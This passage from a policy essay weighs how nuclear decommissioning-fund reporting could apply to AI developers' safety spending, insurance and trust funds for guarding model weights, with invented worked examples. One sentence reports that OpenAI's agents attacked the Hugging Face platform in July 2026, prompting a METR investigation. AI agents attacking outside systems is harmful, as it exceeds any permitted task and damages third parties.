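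The definition of safety work matters as much as the percentage. Suppose a company spends $400 million of its $3 billion research budget on safety. To reach one-third, it could spend another $600 million on safety, or it could reclassify $600 million of existing work on reliability and content filtering as safety. Some of that existing work might well make its models safer, but reclassifying it would change only the accounts. A reporting rule would need to specify which work counts as safety before anyone could compare companies.

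The total behind a percentage can be just as ambiguous, as in OpenAI's pledge. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, the company said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge didn't include computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be only 10 percent of the total after one year and 2.5 percent after three.

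OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently never received the 20 percent share of computing power it was promised. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the 20 percent. The sources also said it was never clear how the company would calculate that figure. OpenAI had not published the total on which the percentage was based or a yearly schedule, so outsiders could not measure any shortfall.

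A yearly statement of the computing power promised and used would have made the pledge much easier to check. The pledge would still have differed from decommissioning funding, because a continuing share of the company's research budget supports safety work while the company operates but would disappear with the rest of the budget if the company failed.

### Money to compensate for harm

Compulsory insurance is meant for cases where an AI system causes more damage than its developer can pay for. A company that expects to go bankrupt in such a case has less reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposed making frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic AI incidents and requiring them to insure that liability. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence. Gabriel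 Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also supported compulsory insurance.

Insurance could also make developers more careful before anything goes wrong, if insurers charged less for safer models. *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, develops this argument and proposes combining insurance with safety standards and audits. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there have been few large AI losses to learn from, so they may charge too little for a catastrophic risk, limit their cover or refuse it.

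In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that California uses to define a catastrophe.

Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposed that the government provide the cover that private insurers could not. Developers would have to join the scheme and pay fees based on experts' estimates of the risk, and the government would use some of the money to support continuing safety research. A company's report would have to separate research funding from the government's promise to pay victims, because money the company has already spent on research cannot compensate anyone.

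The American state laws do little to secure compensation. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois acts give the public no new right to sue for violations. California's SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, but does not require the developer to have the money to pay if it loses.

Compensation is not a close match for decommissioning funding either. American reactor owners must carry accident insurance separately. An accident may never happen, and its cost could range from trivial to enormous, whereas a reactor owner knows from the start that it will have to dismantle the plant and can estimate the cost from the work involved.

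### Money for duties a developer leaves behind

The closest AI counterpart to a decommissioning fund would be money set aside for defined duties if a developer failed or withdrew a model. A bankrupt company could still have copies of a dangerous model on its servers. Someone might have to guard or delete them, preserve records for investigators and help customers safely stop using the model. Like decommissioning costs, these costs could arise when the company's revenue ended.

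None of the rules or proposals described above reserves money specifically for carrying out a developer's safety duties if it fails. Some create duties that could continue after a developer gets into financial trouble. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years, and large developers must describe how they protect unreleased models. But the act does not require a developer to put money in a trust or provide a guarantee so that someone else could take over these duties.

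A surety bond could fill that gap, but its purpose would depend on what triggered payment. A bond that paid after a court awarded damages would compensate victims. To work like a reactor owner's decommissioning bond, a bond would have to pay when a developer abandoned a model, so that the money could fund the model's safe withdrawal.

One recent case gives an idea of what a defined duty might cost. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the research organisation METR investigated. It used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The figure covers only the credits for one investigation, so it is a poor guide to the cost of withdrawing a whole model. If the company had collapsed, an investigator could not count on free credits and would need another source of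 money for the same work.

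## An adequacy report for AI safety, part by part

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for governing AI that draw on nuclear regulation. They cover risk management, oversight, liability and learning from incidents, and some treat the NRC as a blueprint for an AI regulator. The review describes the proposals as quite optimistic that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. Decommissioning funding is a narrower precedent than reactor safety, because the only question is whether an owner will have enough money for a known task.

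The nuclear funding system has six working parts, and each has a possible counterpart for AI:

| Part | For a reactor | For an AI developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined duty | Reduce radioactivity until the NRC can end the licence | Guard or delete abandoned models and handle incidents for a fixed period | "Making AI safe" has no end point |
| Cost formula | Base amount × growth in labour, energy and burial costs | Base amount × growth in pay, computing and service costs | The amount of work can change faster than prices |
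| Money held apart | Trust fund outside the owner's control | Trust fund, bond or insurance | Safety research needs the money now |
| Projection | Balance at the expected shutdown date | Balance on the day the developer fails | Nobody knows that day in advance |
| Regulator's check | Staff recalculate the amount and review the balance | Staff or auditors check the balance and what counts as safety | Research can serve safety and capability at once |
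| Deadline for correction | Two or five years during operation, none after closure | Weeks or months | Late research does not make up for lost time |

The writers discussed below each address only some of these parts. Matching their proposals to the nuclear system and judging the fit are inferences that go beyond what they argue.

### What would fill each place

If a developer failed, someone would still have to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Developers have already accepted this duty while they are in business. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that each policy it examined commits the developer to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as its models become more dangerous.

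To be covered by a fund, the duty also needs an end point. It could end when every copy is deleted, or when the weights are sold to a company that takes over the same duties. The possibility of a sale makes this unlike decommissioning. A closed reactor is mostly a burden, but a bankrupt developer's weights might be its most valuable asset, and its creditors would want the highest price. Guards paid by the fund could refuse to hand the weights to an unsuitable buyer only if a law let them.

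A trust fund or a catastrophe bond can keep the money apart from the developer's own funds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a bond in which a separate legal entity holds the investors' money as collateral. The developer pays the investors a regular return, and the entity pays out some or all of the collateral if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. The money would therefore remain available if the developer collapsed, but a bond with that trigger would not pay for guards just because the developer ran out of cash.

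Safety research fits this part of the system badly, because money held in a trust isn't being spent on research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company might divide its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety. Under its main assumptions, the company should do more of its safety work early, since knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer.

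Long correction deadlines are harder to justify for AI safety than for decommissioning funds. A reactor owner that deposits late can make the fund whole by adding the missed earnings, but a developer that postpones safety research cannot use the results in models it has already built. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests a trigger instead of a deadline. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, policy would encourage developers to move resources from that research to safer uses, such as making further automation safer. Developers would then be expected to act when the danger rose, whether or not their accounts showed a gap.

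The regulator needs a standard to check reports against. In a blueprint for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to hold developers' safety frameworks to minimum standards that define adequacy, with independent assurance that developers comply. Those standards would apply to safety practices, so a funding test would also need a required sum.

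### An invented example: a fund for a failed developer

All the costs, prices and balances in this example are invented. Suppose a law requires each large developer to provide enough money for a caretaker to secure its weights and handle incidents for two years after it fails. The regulator estimates the cost for one developer at 2026 prices:

| Item | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| 30 security staff at $600,000 a year each | $36 million |
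| 20 incident staff at $600,000 a year each | $24 million |
| Computing power for storage, monitoring and investigations | $25 million |
| Legal work, records and notices to customers | $15 million |
| Total | $100 million |

Staff make up 60 percent of the total, computing power 25 percent and other services 15 percent. A formula like the NRC's would use these shares as weights:

**required amount = $100 million × (0.60S + 0.25C + 0.15V)**

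S, C and V are the current prices of staff, computing power and other services as multiples of their 2026 levels. Suppose that by 2028 staff cost 20 percent more, an hour of computing costs 20 percent less and other services cost 10 percent more. The calculation is then:

$100 million × (0.60 × 1.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 1.10) = $108.5 million

The developer's trust fund holds $60 million, so the shortfall is $48.5 million. The developer could deposit that sum or buy a surety bond for it.

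The same developer might pass under the rules for a rate-regulated reactor owner. If it planned to deposit $9 million at the end of each of the next five years, and the fund earned 2 percent a year above the growth of costs, the balance would reach about $113 million. But this projection assumes that the developer stays in business for five years. The fund exists in case it doesn't, and the deposits would then stop just when the caretaker needed the money. A test for this duty should therefore count only the present balance and any guarantee that would pay at once.

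The formula can also miss a change in the work itself. Suppose the developer stores its weights at twice as many data centres by 2028, so the caretaker would need 60 security staff instead of 30. The extra staff would add $43.2 million at 2028 prices, bringing the true cost to $151.7 million and the shortfall to $91.7 million, but the formula would still give a cost of $108.5 million. The NRC's formula has the same fault. An AI formula could include the number of sites that hold weights, much as the NRC's includes a reactor's thermal power. The developer could also estimate the whole cost again every year.

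How heavy a burden $108.5 million would be depends on the company's revenue. For a developer just above California's $500 million threshold, it is about 22 percent of a year's revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so it is about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue for those six months. A bond would be much cheaper than cash at first. At the roughly 4 percent a year that Kass assumed for reactor owners' letters of credit, covering the $48.5 million shortfall would cost about $1.9 million a year, though a bank might well charge a young AI company more.

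### An invented example: a required share of research

This developer is invented too. It spends $2 billion a year on research, including $60 million, or 3 percent, on safety. A new rule requires 10 percent. The developer hires nobody and moves no computing power. It decides that its work on reliability, which makes its products give more consistent answers, is safety work:

| | First report | Second report |
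|---|---|---|
| Safety | $60 million | $240 million |
| Reliability | $180 million | $0 |
| Other research | $1,760 million | $1,760 million |
| Safety share | 3% | 12% |
| Compared with the required $200 million | $140 million short | $40 million over |

A reader of the two reports would see a serious shortfall and a quick correction, even though every employee was doing the same job as before. Requiring the first report to be restated under the new definition would reveal that only the definition had changed, because the safety share would then be 12 percent in both.

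The developer could also reach 12 percent by shrinking the total. If it moved $1.5 billion of model training out of its research budget, the original $60 million would be 12 percent of the remaining $500 million. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball defines AI research spending more firmly, as costs that American accounting standards recognise and that are "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, excluding general overhead. Companies could still disagree about what "predominantly" means.

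How much of the $180 million should count depends on whose definition the regulator adopts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they allocate computing power, among other things. Anthropic gave its own figures for a sample week in July. Safety took about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research, and 12 percent of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. If work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability. Under that rule, the invented developer could count its reliability work only if it helped safety more than capability, but the developer itself would decide whether it did.

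Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a stricter test, under which work with any positive effect on capability counts as capability. Most of the $180 million would probably fail it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward counting work as capability, because they want a definition that holds up when companies reframe their work. Both approaches are meant to limit the development of stronger models. If used to measure safety spending, they would leave out some real safety work that also makes models more useful.

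A third approach avoids most of the sorting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and to publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. A developer that relabelled its reliability work as safety research would have to give the improvements to its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models, for fear of revealing how those models work. The group would set the minimum at 5 percent at first, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted it on capability, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

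Even with an agreed definition, the share may be too small to measure. In an example disclosure by Dean and Larsen, research that does little for capability takes 4 percent of all computing power. They think additional auditing measures could limit errors to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error could be larger than the 4 percent being measured. Such an audit could detect a large cut in capability research, which takes 64 percent in their example, but could not establish whether a company had met a 5 percent minimum for safety. The choice of total matters too, because 4 percent of all computing power in their example is about 6 percent of the computing power used for research.

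### Whether anyone can write the formula

There is little record of what it costs to close down a frontier developer, so any base amount would be partly a guess. The NRC's contractors had a similar problem in 1978 and greatly underestimated the labour. But AI developers already guard their weights and respond to incidents, so their current payrolls and computing bills would be a reasonable starting point for a fund that pays someone else to continue that work.

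The cost of compensating for a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the NRC updates its rules after incidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whereas people who worry about an AI takeover often describe it as final, leaving no chance to learn from it. It also mentions a possible counterargument, that most AI failures so far have been observable and have left room to improve. Those smaller failures could help estimate the cost of handling incidents, but not the cost of the worst case.

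Supporters of insurance think other methods could replace a record of losses. Trout draws on nuclear accident insurance and expects insurers to model how a catastrophe might happen. His proposed government scheme would include the developers among the experts who estimate the danger. It would score the experts' answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which encourages honesty by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The scheme could produce a fee for each developer, but it could not show that the experts were right, and a regulator would have trouble defending the result as a required amount.

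Costs may also change faster than the rules. In Gan's scenario, installed computing power doubles every six months, so a developer's would grow 16-fold over a two-year reporting interval. A sum written into law would soon be out of date, so the law could instead set the duty and the method of calculation and let the regulator update the figures, as the NRC does when it updates waste burial costs without writing a new rule.

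The NRC can update its base amounts, but it still uses the ones it adopted in 1988. An expiry date on each AI base amount would force a review. Developers could also report after events that change the work, such as finishing a powerful new model or moving weights to another data centre. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the allocation of computing power every two weeks, which makes sense for a figure that changes that quickly, but a trust fund would not need such frequent reports.

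### What a funding figure would leave out

Spending on safety does not show that an AI model is safe, because a developer could put a quarter of its computing power into safety projects that achieve nothing. Gan's results depend on the assumption that safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger. Under that assumption, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in his main scenario.

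AI Futures Project accepts that limits on computing power are an imperfect way to control risk. Ideally, it would have outside assessors estimate the danger from each company and let the government set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. But it warns that companies would press the assessors to find less risk, and that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are harder to manipulate in this way, though they measure something less important.

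The best reply is to make a narrower claim about what the figure shows. A decommissioning fund does not show that a reactor is running safely, and the NRC does not use it for that purpose. A fund for guarding model weights would show only that a caretaker could afford the guards. The share of research devoted to safety would show how a company was dividing its resources, and readers would need to see it alongside the company's risk assessments.

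Companies may also treat a minimum as enough. GAO's comparison showed that a reactor fund can meet the NRC's minimum while covering little more than half of the licensee's own estimate. ARI's proposal carries a similar risk, because if meeting a minimum standard counts as adequate, there is little reason to ask whether a developer should do more. For a fund, the regulator could require the developer to report both the formula amount and its own estimate. In the first invented example, a reader would then see both $108.5 million and $151.7 million and could ask about the difference.

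A required share of research has no such simple remedy. If a law required 5 percent, a company that now spent 8 percent might cut back and point to its compliance. That would be a drawback of the rule, to weigh against the extra spending by companies now below 5 percent.

### Falling markets and closed accounts

A downturn in AI could hurt the developer, its fund and its guarantors together. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because natural disasters have little connection with financial markets, but AI Frontiers points out that AI risks are different. Anthropic could spend as much as $807 billion over ten years under its contracts for chips, data centres and other computing capacity, according to a New York Times tally that The Indian Express cited in October 2026, although some of those contracts are conditional. If demand for AI collapsed, a developer with such commitments could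 need cash at the same time as the suppliers and investors that might have guaranteed its duties.

In 2009, most reactor owners could wait for the market to recover because they would not need the money for decades. A failed AI developer's caretaker would not have that time, so the fund should hold cash or short-term government debt, with no shares in AI companies. The lower return would matter little because the fund is meant to be able to pay on any day, not to grow over 40 years.

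Guarantors need similar care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and bars "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A captive would add little protection if its parent failed. Trout also recommends a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major developers. Such a mutual would have the expertise to monitor its members, but they could all weaken at once, so it would need reserves or reinsurance from outside the industry. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund this research. A related proposal in Lawfare, for frontier firms to share liability, has the same weakness in an industry-wide crash.

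A regulator might also lack access to the accounts. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, though it did state that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. Even invited reviewers may be unable to publish everything they find. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

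This problem is manageable for a trust fund. The trustee could send the balance straight to the regulator, which would be a stronger check than the NRC's old practice of comparing a licensee's figure with a bank statement. Reporting the balance would not reveal how a model works. The regulator would also need to know where the weights are and how many people guard them, but it could keep that information confidential.

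Checking a research share requires far more access. Gan notes that computing power can be detected and counted, and that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell what the research is for. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every use of computing power, that an outside auditor verify the totals, and that the public receive descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capability work. Outsiders could then question those descriptions without seeing all the company's files.

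The auditor's independence would also matter. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies might pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each at the spending levels it considered. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could drop an assessor whose findings it disliked. The proposal is a small example of a charge set by formula and held outside the company's control, although it would pay for checking safety, not the safety work itself.

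### What an adequacy report could achieve

The objections are mostly about how good the figure would be, but companies now often publish no figure at all, which is why outsiders could not test OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. Anthropic published a figure for one week, which shows that a company can disclose a share without giving away its methods. One week chosen by the company is weak evidence about a whole year, but regular reports would fix that.

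Dean and Larsen would first put their disclosure in the safety framework that California already requires, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect the chief executive and board would then check the numbers carefully to avoid making a false statement. That seems plausible, and the checking would be useful even if the regulator rarely audited anyone. California's penalties may be too low to make a large company much more careful.

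Common figures would also allow fairer comparisons between companies. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* shows how hard such comparisons are to make from public information. Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic published many of its safety posts on a separate site, which the count had apparently missed. Another reader argued that outsiders can't know the true share, because companies publish little of the research that improves their best models. If a rule required companies to report using shared definitions, the figures would not depend on what each company chose to publish.

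Regular reports could also give early warning. The 2009 reports revealed the reactor funds' shortfalls while every affected plant was still operating. A developer's report could likewise reveal a gap while the company still had revenue to close it. Successive reports might show the share of computing power used for safety falling from 6 to 5 to 3 percent as a company prepared a major release. Journalists, investors and the company's own staff could then ask why, even if the law set no minimum.

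Only money held separately has the last advantage. If a developer went bankrupt without a trust, the caretaker would have to compete with chip suppliers, lenders and other creditors for whatever was left, and people harmed by a stolen model might not yet know they had a claim. The nuclear evidence is encouraging because bankruptcy courts, as Kass noted, have kept creditors away from decommissioning trusts. AI trusts would need equally clear legal terms, and a court could still reverse a deposit that a developer made shortly before it failed.

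### The conditions for each kind of obligation

Money for duties after a developer's failure is the best candidate for a nuclear-style report. It has a task that someone can describe and cost, and the money is useless to the caretaker unless it survives the company. The transfer would work if a law met these conditions:

- It lists the duties, says when they end and names who takes over.
- It gives the caretaker control of the weights, and makes any buyer accept the remaining duties.
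- It requires the full amount from the start, in safe assets or an independent guarantee, with no credit for future deposits or growth.
- It requires a new cost estimate every year and after any major change in the models or where the developer stores them.
- It lets the regulator get the balance from the trustee and gives the developer no more than about 90 days to correct a shortfall.

The nuclear record gives some support to the 90-day limit, because the owners of Beaver Valley 1 and Perry increased their guarantees within that time in 2013. The conditions would still not cover a model whose weights the developer has already published for anyone to download. No caretaker can secure those weights, so the fund could pay only for handling incidents.

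Part of the decommissioning reporting system could be used for compensation for harm. A law would first have to set how much liability each developer must cover, as American law does for reactor accidents. The developer could then report its insurance, bonds and other cover against that amount. The regulator would check that the insurer was independent and that the policy did not exclude the catastrophes it was meant to cover. A developer could meet this requirement and still cause damage many times greater than its cover, so the report should describe the required sum as a legal limit rather than the likely cost of an accident.

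The share of research devoted to safety is least suited to a pass-or-fail test. Gan found that committing to a fixed share in advance has little downside, but only if the safety work does not also advance capability, which developers and auditors find hardest to settle. Companies could first publish the share with no required minimum, using common definitions of safety work and total research, and restate earlier years' figures whenever a definition changed. A minimum would make sense once auditors could measure the share with an error well below the minimum itself. Until then, AI Futures Project's proposed publication rule may be the better way to enforce a minimum, since a company that had to give its results away would gain little by passing off commercial research as safety work.
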